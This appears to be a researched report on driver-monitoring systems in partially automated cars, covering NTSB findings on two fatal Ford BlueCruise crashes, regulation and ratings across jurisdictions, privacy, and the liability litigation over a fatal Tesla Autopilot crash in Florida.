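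Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of such systems. The version without head position was right 88 percent of the time, but software that never gave a warning would have been right about 93 percent of the time, because drivers were usually attentive. For the same reason, the 95.8 percent that Rezaei and Azarmi report is hard to interpret without knowing how often drivers were unready and which kind of mistake the software made. At Level 3, classing an unready driver as ready is much more dangerous than the reverse, because the car may then hand over to someone who cannot drive it.

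### Why thoughts and alcohol are hard to detect

The NTSB distinguishes deliberate misuse, such as watching a video, from unintentional mind-wandering when the driver has too little to do. Gaze cameras can detect much of the deliberate misuse, but a driver who is thinking about work may still have both eyes on the road, and a camera would class that driver as attentive. When a driver's mind wanders, cameras have little to measure except subtle changes in how the eyes scan the road, which also vary with traffic and from person to person.

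Alcohol poses a similar problem over a longer period. Drunk drivers don't all look or drive alike, and one person's normal steering may resemble another's after several drinks. Brown and colleagues tried to detect intoxication from five-minute stretches of driving. Their software did no better than chance unless they adjusted for each driver's sober driving. The same adjustment raised the share of drowsy cases caught from 17 to 92 percent, but it also raised false alarms among non-drowsy cases from 7 to 32 percent.

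A car can learn its owner's habits over weeks of sober driving, but it has no such record for someone who has borrowed it, and the record may be wrong if the owner often drives after drinking. Partial automation also makes impairment harder to detect, because much of the evidence in ordinary driving comes from steering and lane position, which reveal little about the driver while the car is steering. Ford's separate drowsiness monitor, which uses variation in steering, works only when the driver steers manually. The BlueCruise camera system was designed to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment.

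Once a car detects that a driver is impaired or inattentive, it still has to respond in a way that suits the cause. A chime may bring a distracted driver's eyes back to the road at once, but it won't make a drunk driver fit to drive. Brown and colleagues found that their software had mixed success in telling distraction, drowsiness and intoxication apart. Sensors that measure alcohol directly, from the driver's breath or through the skin by touch, avoid some of this guesswork. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to consider both.

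In 2021, Congress ordered the US Department of Transportation to require technology to prevent impaired driving in all new passenger vehicles, with a final rule due by November 2024. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 18,000. It later planned to finish analysing them by November 2026 and gave no date for proposing a rule. In 2023, 12,429 people died in American crashes involving at least one alcohol-impaired driver.

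### San Antonio: glances that restarted the timer

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a 2022 Ford Mach-E home to Houston on Interstate 10 in San Antonio. BlueCruise was in hands-free mode, and he was following directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane ahead. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), where the limit was 70 mph. The Honda's driver died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries. The Ford's records show that neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the crash.

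The Ford's driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 12 seconds. The road was lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A woman driving ahead of the Ford without automation had changed lanes in time.

| Time before impact | What the Ford recorded |
|---|---|
| 29 seconds | Visual and audible warning to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Second visual and audible warning |
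| 5.0 to 3.6 seconds | Driver looks at the central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 seconds | Driver looks at the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 seconds | Driver looks at the central screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 seconds | Driver looks at the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 seconds | Driver looks at the central screen |
| Last 0.2 seconds | Driver looks at the road |

The camera measured these glances well enough for them to be reconstructed afterwards. Yet the system classed the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence, because each glance at the road restarted the timer. He had looked at the road for one second out of those five, never for longer than 0.4 seconds at a time, and told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all."

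People often miss an unexpected hazard when they look only briefly. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched short clips of driving scenes. When only 1 percent of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time. A driver on a quiet motorway at night has just as little reason to expect a stationary car.

The running count used by Brown and colleagues would have given a different result from Ford's timer. Even if the count had been at zero with five seconds left before the crash, it would have reached two seconds at least 2.2 seconds before impact. That is probably too late for most drivers to avoid a crash at 120 km/h. But the count would probably have been high already, because the driver had looked away for long enough to trigger a warning shortly before.

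The NTSB estimated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the final 30 seconds. That total includes all of the long glance that led to the first warning, but most of that glance happened before the 30 seconds began, so the true figure could be as low as 10 seconds. The main criticism, that Ford's system treated a long series of glances as separate events, doesn't depend on this estimate.

An inattentive driver could not rely on the car to brake. Ford designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow for vehicles its sensors had never detected moving when the car was travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h). Ford was concerned that the system might mistake a sign or a bridge for a vehicle and brake for no reason. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was on but did not activate. Ford told investigators it would not expect current systems of this type to detect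 a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at night and at such a speed. In both the braking system and the driver monitor, Ford had accepted misses in order to reduce false alarms.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the driver did not respond because they were distracted, probably by the navigation system. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. It also listed two contributing factors: the car could not detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda was in the lane, perhaps because its driver was drunk. The Honda driver's blood alcohol concentration was probably above 0.3 percent, nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes intoxication.

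### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the windscreen

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, another 2022 Mach-E was travelling through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Its 23-year-old driver had been using hands-free BlueCruise for 86 seconds. The limit was 45 mph (72 km/h), and the car was doing 72.4 mph (117 km/h) when it hit a Hyundai Elantra in the left lane. According to police, the Elantra's driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota Prius to help. The impact pushed both cars into a passing Toyota Corolla. The two men who died were the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver, who was getting out. The Ford's driver had minor injuries, and prosecutors later charged her.

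Again, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the crash. Twenty-six seconds before impact, the car had warned her to look at the road, and three seconds later it recorded that her eyes were on the road. For the last five seconds it recorded her as looking at the windscreen and classed her as attentive, this time with high confidence.

A single image from the driver-facing camera, taken two seconds before impact, suggests otherwise. She was sitting upright with her eyes open and her forearms on the steering wheel. Her left thumb was wrapped around a dark object in her hand. The object had a straight lower edge and was mostly out of the picture. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at the time, but investigators never obtained the phone, so they could not check its apps.

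Investigators therefore tested whether a driver could look at a phone without the system detecting it. They put a man of similar height in the seat of a stationary Mach-E, matched the camera's view to the crash image, and had him hold a phone at the top of the wheel. When he looked at the phone, whether it was upright or sideways, the system classed his gaze as on the windscreen. When he looked at the top of the wheel without the phone, it correctly classed his gaze as on the instruments. The camera was mounted below the phone and faced the driver, so it could not see what was between him and the road. A more sensitive gaze threshold would not have helped, because the timer for looking away from the road never started.

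The driver was also drunk. The NTSB used a hospital test taken about three and a half hours after the crash to estimate that her blood alcohol concentration was 0.14 to 0.19 percent when it happened. The legal limit was 0.08. A blood test also found the main active ingredient of cannabis, though the level could not show how recently she had used it. The BlueCruise monitoring system was not designed to detect alcohol or cannabis use.

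The road curved, so a driver travelling at 71 mph would have had the Elantra in view for about five seconds, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars and may have blocked part of the view, but the Ford recorded too little data to establish when the Genesis changed lanes. The Ford's sensors registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence score of zero, and emergency braking required a score of five. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

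The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol and distracted, probably by the phone. Cannabis may have worsened her impairment. The NTSB attributed the distraction to her overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to combine its speed-limiting function properly with BlueCruise. That function was optional, and even with it on, she could have set the car to cruise at 65 mph in the 45 mph zone.

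### The recommendations and Ford's response

When it announced its findings on 31 March 2026, the NTSB (2026) called for standard performance requirements for driver monitoring and for better federal oversight. The NTSB investigates crashes but cannot make rules, so its findings took the form of recommendations. Those on driver monitoring went to both NHTSA and Ford:

- warn drivers about short glances that add up over a longer period
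- distinguish a look at the road from a look at something held in front of it
- time the warnings, and use more than one sense, so that drivers look away for as little time as possible

The NTSB also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to limit how far above the speed limit drivers can set BlueCruise. It asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines for Level 2 systems. The recommendations to Ford cover new vehicles, so Ford could follow all of them without changing the cars already on the road.

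The NTSB also wants NHTSA to require Level 2 cars to record driver warnings, system faults and whether the system was available, and to notify the maker of serious crashes. Investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help, and in San Antonio the module that should have stored images of the road and the status of BlueCruise recorded nothing. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff read the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB.

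Ford spokesperson Amy Mast said that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise." In the same statement, which ArcaMax carried and Ford also sent to CarPro, the publisher of *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*, Ford called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents" and promised to seriously consider the recommendations. The plural "incidents" is misleading, because the NTSB ruled out intoxication of the Ford driver in San Antonio. Police had examined him at the scene, although no one took a blood test. Alcohol may explain why the Honda was there, but it doesn't explain why the Ford driver failed to notice it. In Shepardson's report for Reuters, Ford notes only that the Mach-E driver was impaired in one of the two crashes, which is accurate.

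The first part of Ford's statement is harder to dismiss, because the monitoring system apparently worked as Ford had designed it to. The NTSB's complaint was about the design. This matters in a product liability case because a car with no manufacturing faults can still have a design defect. CBT News' *NTSB Faults Ford BlueCruise* reports that the board concluded the crashes would still have occurred with an updated version of BlueCruise. NHTSA had three investigations into BlueCruise pending at the time, and CBT News reports that it had raised its inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, in January 2025.

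Better emergency braking could limit the harm when monitoring fails. From September 2029, a US standard will require most new light vehicles to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to at least start braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph that starts braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. In the crash data it cites, that drop in speed reduces the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent.

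### Tesla's recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles to add safeguards to Autopilot, as CBT News notes. The recall followed an investigation by NHTSA, which thought that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent foreseeable misuse. The fix required only a software update, which made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automated steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were attentive.

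In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second inquiry to assess whether this remedy was adequate. Crashes had continued in cars with the update, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could then reverse. The inquiry was still open in late 2025. It raises the question, for any such recall, of whether regulators should judge a remedy by the warnings it adds or by what drivers then do. Drivers can learn to answer warnings without paying more attention, as they did in the IIHS study, so a count of answered warnings would make a system look better than it was.

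### Rules and ratings

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together. NHTSA told investigators that SAE International had shown little interest but that NHTSA could do the work alone, and it presented early research results in November 2025. NHTSA also has voluntary guidelines for in-car screens, which say that a task should not require any single glance longer than two seconds, or glances totaling more than 12 seconds. Each of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at his screen was within the two-second limit.

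Europe has gone further, with two overlapping sets of rules. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers the approval of Level 2 systems in countries that apply it. It requires the car to check that the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if not, and stop if the driver doesn't respond. A later amendment made it possible to approve systems for hands-free driving on motorways. The European Union's rule on distraction warnings applies to cars with or without automation. It has covered new models since July 2024 and all new cars since 7 July 2026.

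| Rule or rating | Longest look away before a warning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | 5 seconds | Required for approval of Level 2 systems |
| EU distraction-warning rule | 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h; 6 seconds from 20 to 50 km/h | Required in all new cars |
| Euro NCAP | 3 seconds, or 10 seconds in total within any 30 | Voluntary; needed for top safety ratings |
| Ford BlueCruise in the 2022 Mach-E | 5 seconds | Maker's own choice |

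The EU limits apply mainly to looking down, for instance at a phone in the lap, so they might not cover a phone held up against the windscreen, which Ford's system missed. The rules of Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, come closest to covering what the drivers did in the two BlueCruise crashes. Euro NCAP's running total of time spent looking away restarts only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds, and cars must also detect a phone held at several positions on the steering wheel, including just below the driver's view of the road. In San Antonio, where the car gave a warning eight seconds before impact, the three-second limit would have produced one at least two seconds earlier. The ten-second total might have triggered another, depending on glances that the car did not record.

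China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems in September 2025 and planned to apply it from 2027. The draft calls for cars to monitor both the driver's hands and where the driver is looking, which would rule out systems that rely on steering torque alone.

American buyers can consult ratings from IIHS and Consumer Reports. These ratings put pressure on carmakers but do not replace a standard. IIHS testers hold a phone-sized object and try to fool the hands-on check, for example with a weight on the wheel. Their tests of head and eye tracking partly overlap with Euro NCAP's. IIHS and Consumer Reports have disagreed about some vehicles, but both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its competitors.

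### Privacy

A camera that tracks the driver's gaze on every trip can also record passengers and what people are holding if its view is wide enough. Any record of someone's drowsiness or drinking would interest an insurer, an employer or the police. Drivers may refuse such systems or cover the lens, and Brown and colleagues mention doubts about acceptance as one obstacle to eye tracking.

EU law requires distraction and drowsiness systems to work as a closed loop. The car may keep only the data it needs for the warning, must delete it straight after processing, and may not make it available to third parties. Ford required drivers to agree to share data before they first used BlueCruise, although they could opt out later and keep the feature. Randomly selected cars sent Ford a record of when the driver looked away, with the time and speed. The car also saved a picture of the driver when it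 crashed.

Without those records, no one would know what happened in San Antonio and Philadelphia. If a strict rule had required immediate deletion, any remaining record would have shown the Philadelphia driver as attentive. But investigators don't need continuous video. The NTSB's proposed list of data for crash recorders includes warnings and faults but not pictures of the driver. A car could overwrite its gaze data every minute or so and preserve them only after a crash. Owners could still legitimately object that their own car was keeping evidence against them, and a legislature would have to weigh that objection against the interests of the people they hit. Rezaei and Azarmi also mention federated learning, in which each car improves the software using its own footage and sends back only the changes to the model. This protects drivers' privacy while makers develop a system, but it does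 not determine who may see the data after a crash.

### Whether warnings change behaviour

There is good evidence that warnings make drivers look up, but much weaker evidence that they reduce crashes. In Victor and colleagues' track test, reminders made drivers look up, but more than a quarter of those who received them still hit the obstacle.

Frequent warnings are part of the problem. The NTSB cites a study of drivers using a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel, in which the first hands-off warning came on average once every 3.2 miles, or about every three minutes at 60 mph. Drivers who hear a chime that often, nearly always with no danger in sight, have good reason to treat it as a request to touch the wheel.

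Both BlueCruise drivers responded to warnings shortly before they crashed. The San Antonio driver was looking at his screen again within three seconds of the second warning. The Philadelphia driver looked up, probably raising her phone as she did, and the NTSB took the way she held it as a sign that she was avoiding further alerts. The agency regards monitoring as only one way to keep drivers engaged and prefers designs that give them a reason to stay involved. For instance, a car with shared steering can hold the lane a little less precisely so that the driver can feel that it needs help, though this works only with hands on the wheel.

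## Dividing civil liability between an inattentive driver and the manufacturer

When a Level 2 car hits someone while its driver is looking away, the injured person can usually sue both the driver, for not watching the road, and the manufacturer, for selling a car that made it easy to look away. A jury can accept both claims and divide the loss. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver mostly responsible for a 2019 crash but still ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

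### Two claims from one crash

Negligence by the driver of a Level 2 car is usually easy to prove, since a phone record or an admission to the police may be enough to show that the driver was not watching the road. Collecting full compensation is harder, because a private driver's insurance may cover only a fraction of the loss from a death or a lifelong injury. Claimants therefore have a strong reason to pursue the manufacturer as well.

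| Claim | Against | What the claimant has to show | Where it often fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Driver | A careful driver would have been watching and avoided the crash | The driver cannot pay |
| Design defect | Maker | The design was unreasonably dangerous and contributed to the crash | The driver might have looked away in any car |
| Failure to warn | Maker | Warnings were inadequate, and better ones would have made a difference | The driver ignored the warnings or already knew the danger |
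| Misrepresentation | Maker | The maker made false statements, and someone relied on them | Nobody can show that this driver saw them |

Misrepresentation claims suit buyers' complaints better than they suit crashes. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports on a suit by Tesla owners who accuse the company of deceiving them about what their cars could do. Tesla argues that there is no proof every owner in the class saw the statement at issue on its website. A crash victim who was not driving faces a further difficulty, because the advertising, if it misled anyone, misled the driver.

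### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The two-lane rural road is mostly unlit and ends at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car went through the junction at 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

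McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds away at that speed.

Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. The fullest public account of the evidence is the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims and experts a jury should hear. At summary judgment, a judge must view disputed evidence in the claimants' favour, so the order establishes only what a jury could reasonably believe.

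### The car's records and the driver's account

McGee told police at the scene that he had been "using cruise control" and that he hit the brakes the minute he sat up. The facts the court treated as undisputed differ on both points. Off the motorway, the car's cruise control would not go above 45 mph. McGee had used the accelerator to reach 62 mph, and he did not brake before hitting the Tahoe. He may not have been lying, since people who have just been in a fatal crash are unreliable witnesses to which pedals they pressed. But a court with only his account would have blamed the cruise control for a speed he chose.

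The same records also hurt Tesla's case. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot because he was inattentive. He had often restored it by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. On the final trip he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more warning would have caused another strikeout.

About 66 seconds before the crash, the display showed McGee a message that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. He got no further alert until 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot switched off with a visual message and recorded no reason. In between, the car kept steering, as Tesla had designed it to. McGee therefore controlled the speed but did not have to steer. Steering would have forced him to look up, because a driver who is steering can't search the floor for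 long without leaving the lane.

### What the experts said about the design

The claimants relied on Alan Moore, a crash reconstruction specialist, and Mary Cummings, who works on the safety of autonomous systems. The two experts criticised three features of the design.

The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use it elsewhere, including on Card Sound Road. Tesla's own expert admitted that the company could have restricted it. The 45 mph cap also suggests this, since the car had to detect that it was not on a limited-access road to apply the cap.

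The experts also criticised Tesla's use of steering torque to judge attention. Tesla replied that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds, so a quicker hands-off warning would have made no difference. The court thought this helped the claimants, because McGee had passed the car's attention check with a hand on the wheel and his head near the floor.

Their third criticism was that the car failed to act on a danger it had detected. Video from its cameras, marked with the software's detections, showed that it had registered the stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, but it gave no collision warning and did not brake. Moore believed that an audible warning or automatic braking at that point would have prevented the crash or at least made it much slower.

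Figures in the order allow a rough estimate of what braking or an alarm would have done. Cummings reported that the car had detected the stop sign 61 metres ahead. When Tesla's expert Ryan Harrington recreated the scene in a test, the Tahoe stood about 42 metres beyond the sign. If the car had braked hard on detecting the sign, at 8 metres per second squared, it would have stopped in 48 metres, well short of the Tahoe. If it had only sounded an alarm, and McGee had taken 2.3 seconds to brake (the average response cited after the Xiaomi crash), he would have hit the Tahoe at about 42 km/h instead of 100. McGee was groping for a phone and might have taken longer, and if he had taken 3.7 seconds, the alarm would have made no difference. Tesla also denied that a 2019 car could brake in response to such detections, saying that emergency braking was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane, whereas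 the Tahoe was side-on and off the road.

Harrington's tests also had a weakness, because he ran them with driver assistance switched off, reasoning that McGee had overridden it with the accelerator. The two sides agreed that Autopilot stays on when the driver presses the pedal up to 20 percent of the way, and that McGee never pressed it further. They disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had disabled automatic braking. The judge let the jury see the tests and decide.

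### Misuse, warnings and the driver as sole cause

Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone caused the crash, and testimony from the claimants' experts gave this considerable support. They conceded that people drop phones in every kind of car, that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot, and that restricting Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. Cummings accepted that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot.

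Under Florida law, a claimant only has to show that the defect was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the injury, and there can be several such factors. The court held that a jury could find that the design had made McGee complacent and that he would probably have paid more attention with a safer one. Research on Level 2 driving supports the general claim that drivers pay less attention as they come to trust the system, but it can't establish what McGee would have done that night. The crash statistics are also awkward for the claimants, because Cicchino found no clear difference in crash rates between cars with and without these systems.

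Misuse is a closely related defence. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car can be foolproof and that manufacturers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Under Florida law, a maker is indeed not an insurer, but it can be liable for a defective design. The state has two tests for this. One is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The other is whether the design is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under this second test, misuse helps a maker only if it was hard to foresee. The claimants argued that a driver's conduct would have to be "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre" to relieve Tesla of liability altogether. Reaching for a dropped phone does not fit that description, especially when the car had detected the driver's inattention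 23 times.

The warnings gave Tesla a better argument. Drivers had to enable Autosteer on the touchscreen before first using it, and each time they switched it on, they saw a message to keep their hands on the wheel. McGee accepted that he had known it was his job to notice stop signs. Florida law requires no warning of an obvious danger, and Tesla argued that no danger is more obvious than that of driving without looking.

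The court thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, not the danger Tesla described, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether such reliance was obviously dangerous. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Both parts of his testimony can be true, because a driver may know that he is responsible for braking and still expect the car to do it. Tesla had encouraged such expectations. In a 2016 promotional video, it said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video, and he said Elon Musk's claims had not influenced his purchase.

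A driver who never read a warning usually cannot claim that it was badly written. Florida makes an exception when the manufacturer's fault kept the driver from reading it. The claimants argued that Tesla had hidden its manual in the touchscreen, and Cummings noted that McGee did not know he could open the manual there.

In the track test by Victor and colleagues, some drivers hit the obstacle even though they had been trained on the car's limits. A clearer manual probably wouldn't have prevented those crashes either. This weakens a failure-to-warn claim but strengthens a design claim, because the maker can no longer treat a warning as an adequate substitute for a safer car.

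Tesla's remaining defence was that the car was as good as any in 2019. Florida judges a design by the state of the art when the product was made, but compliance with industry standards is evidence of safety but not conclusive. General Motors already confined Super Cruise to suitable roads. Tesla replied that this was only one company, and that its hands-free system needed stricter limits. Cummings also cited Ford's BlueCruise, but Ford introduced it in 2021, so it is poor evidence of practice in 2019. Tesla also claimed that no car in the world could have prevented the crash, but this concerns automatic braking and doesn't address the argument that tighter limits might have kept McGee from looking away.

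Midpage, a legal research service, records that the judge dismissed the claims of negligent misrepresentation and defective manufacture before trial. The claims of design defect and failure to warn went to the jury.

### From $129 million to $243 million

On 1 August 2025, the jury put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025), which left 67 percent for McGee. The jury valued the claimants' total losses at $129 million, according to Hoodline (2026). *Benavides v. Tesla*, an article on the CarComplaints website, gives the sums Tesla owes, from which the full losses can be calculated.

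| | Full loss | Tesla's 33 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | $59.00 million | $19.47 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70.00 million | $23.10 million |
| Compensatory damages | $129.00 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200.00 million |
| Total owed by Tesla | | $242.57 million |

Tesla does not have to pay McGee's share of the losses, about $86 million. He had already settled with the claimants, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

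Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, so the jury did not reduce them for McGee's fault. They make up more than four fifths of what Tesla owes. Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Autoblog. If Tesla had owed only compensatory damages, refusing the settlement would have saved it about $17 million before legal costs.

### The appeal

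Tesla asked Judge Bloom for judgment in its favour, a new trial or a smaller award. It argued that the experts had speculated, and that evidence about Musk's predictions, other crashes and Tesla's handling of the car's data had inflamed the jury. It also called the compensation excessive, since the jury had awarded Angulo $70 million when the claimants had requested $54 million. The judge refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

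Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which insurers and technology companies' associations joined, argues that ordinary buyers in 2019 did not expect a car to restrict where they used Autopilot, watch them with a camera or brake for objects off the road. It adds that braking for such objects would cause false alarms and rear-end collisions, the trade-off that led Ford to limit its own system.

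The Chamber also warns that makers will abandon safety technology if adding one feature exposes them to claims for omitting others. Fortune (2025) reported that carmakers also worry that juries will blame them even when the driver was reckless. The Chamber's argument is reasonable for emergency braking, which prevents many crashes. It is weaker for automated steering, because the insurance and crash data have not shown that automated steering makes driving safer. The public might lose very little if the fear of lawsuits led a maker to keep it off rural roads.

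The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of something close to criminal recklessness. In *Tesla v. Banner*, decided earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to allow them over another fatal Autopilot crash, and Tesla describes the evidence in the two cases as materially identical. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That argument is weaker, because a company can behave very badly and still cause less than half of a particular loss. The claimants' best evidence of bad conduct was that Tesla had not replied when the NTSB urged six carmakers in 2017 to confine such systems to suitable roads and monitor drivers better. Tesla maintains that this evidence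 was discredited at trial.

The punitive award may be too large even if punitive damages are justified. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. If the court triples the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million and the award would stand. Tripling only Tesla's share would give a cap of about $128 million, and the court would have to reduce the award. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked for the lower cap if the court does not throw out the verdict. Tesla argues that the US Constitution requires a still lower limit, equal to its share of the compensatory damages.

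| If the appeals court | Tesla owes |
|---|---|
| upholds the whole award | $242.6 million |
| caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $170.3 million |
| limits them to the amount of Tesla's share | $85.1 million |
| removes them | $42.6 million |
| rules for Tesla on liability | Nothing |

The court could also order a new trial. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

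### Cases that Tesla won or settled

Tesla won the earlier Autopilot trials. In April 2023, a jury in Los Angeles awarded nothing to Justine Hsu, whose Model S had hit a kerb on a city street with Autopilot on. Some jurors said afterwards that Tesla had warned drivers clearly enough. That October, a jury in Riverside, California, found for Tesla over a crash in which a Model 3 left a motorway and hit a tree, killing its owner, Micah Lee, and injuring his two passengers. Lee had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says that the jury "had no trouble" clearing the company, but the jurors split nine to three.

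These verdicts are compatible with the one in Miami. Hsu and Lee's family both argued mainly that the car had malfunctioned and swerved, so they had to prove a fault that Tesla denied. In *Benavides*, much of the case rested on features that had worked as designed. The victims were also bystanders, who had not bought the car, agreed to its warnings or driven inattentively. A jury may be more willing to compensate them than to compensate a drunk or distracted driver.

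Tesla has settled other cases before they reached a jury, including *Mendoza* in 2026. In February 2023, a Model S hit a fire engine that was shielding an earlier crash scene on a motorway in Walnut Creek, California. The collision killed the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza-Martinez, and injured his brother. The family said he had believed Tesla's claims about what the car could do, and Tesla blamed his own negligence. At trial in California, any fault on the driver's part would have reduced his family's damages but not barred the claim, however large his share. Since 2023, Florida has generally barred recovery by claimants who are more than half to blame for their own injuries, so a driver hurt in a new crash like McGee's and found 67 percent at fault could not collect from the manufacturer.

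A settlement leaves no finding about the design and no percentages of fault for later courts to consider. Defendants also tend to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the number of verdicts is weak evidence of how often Autopilot contributes to crashes.

### When the driver could not have responded

Negligence depends on what a careful person could have done, and an unconscious driver can't steer. So in England and most American states, a driver who has a sudden seizure, faint or heart attack is not negligent if they had no reason to expect it. The driver usually has to prove this. The defence doesn't cover someone who knew of the risk and drove anyway, for instance after skipping medication or ignoring a doctor's advice.

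Two cases involving low blood sugar show the difference. In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1997), a lorry driver crashed into a shop because an undiagnosed condition had deprived his brain of glucose. He did not know he was ill, and the English Court of Appeal held that he had not been negligent. In September 2026, a Georgia appeals court upheld an $8.5 million verdict against a haulage company whose driver forced another lorry off the road during a medical emergency. According to Law360's *Ga. Panel Upholds $8.5M Verdict Over Diabetic Driver Crash*, the driver had a history of failing to manage his diabetes.

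Neither lorry is reported to have had partial automation, but the same reasoning should apply to a Level 2 driver. Having a disability or diagnosis is not negligent in itself, and a driver with well-controlled epilepsy who follows medical advice may have taken all reasonable care. Falling asleep is harder to excuse, because people normally feel drowsy first and can stop driving. Drunkenness is no excuse. A driver monitoring system could affect such cases by leaving a record. If a car had warned its driver of drowsiness four times in an hour, the driver would struggle to argue that falling asleep afterwards was unforeseeable.

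If the defence succeeds, the victim can't recover from the driver and has more reason to sue the maker. The victim could argue that the maker should have predicted that some drivers would collapse, and that a car already tracking the driver's eyes should notice and stop. The maker could answer that its Level 2 system kept the car in its lane for longer than an ordinary car would have stayed there.

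### The European Union's new rules

The EU has replaced its 1985 product liability law with a new Product Liability Directive. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to write it into national law. Cars sold before then remain under the old rules, so both sets of rules will apply for many years.

The directive treats software itself as a product and extends the maker's responsibility beyond the day of sale. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market, but this defence fails if the defect came from a software update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A company that loosened its attention warnings through an update would be responsible for the result, even if the car was safe when sold.

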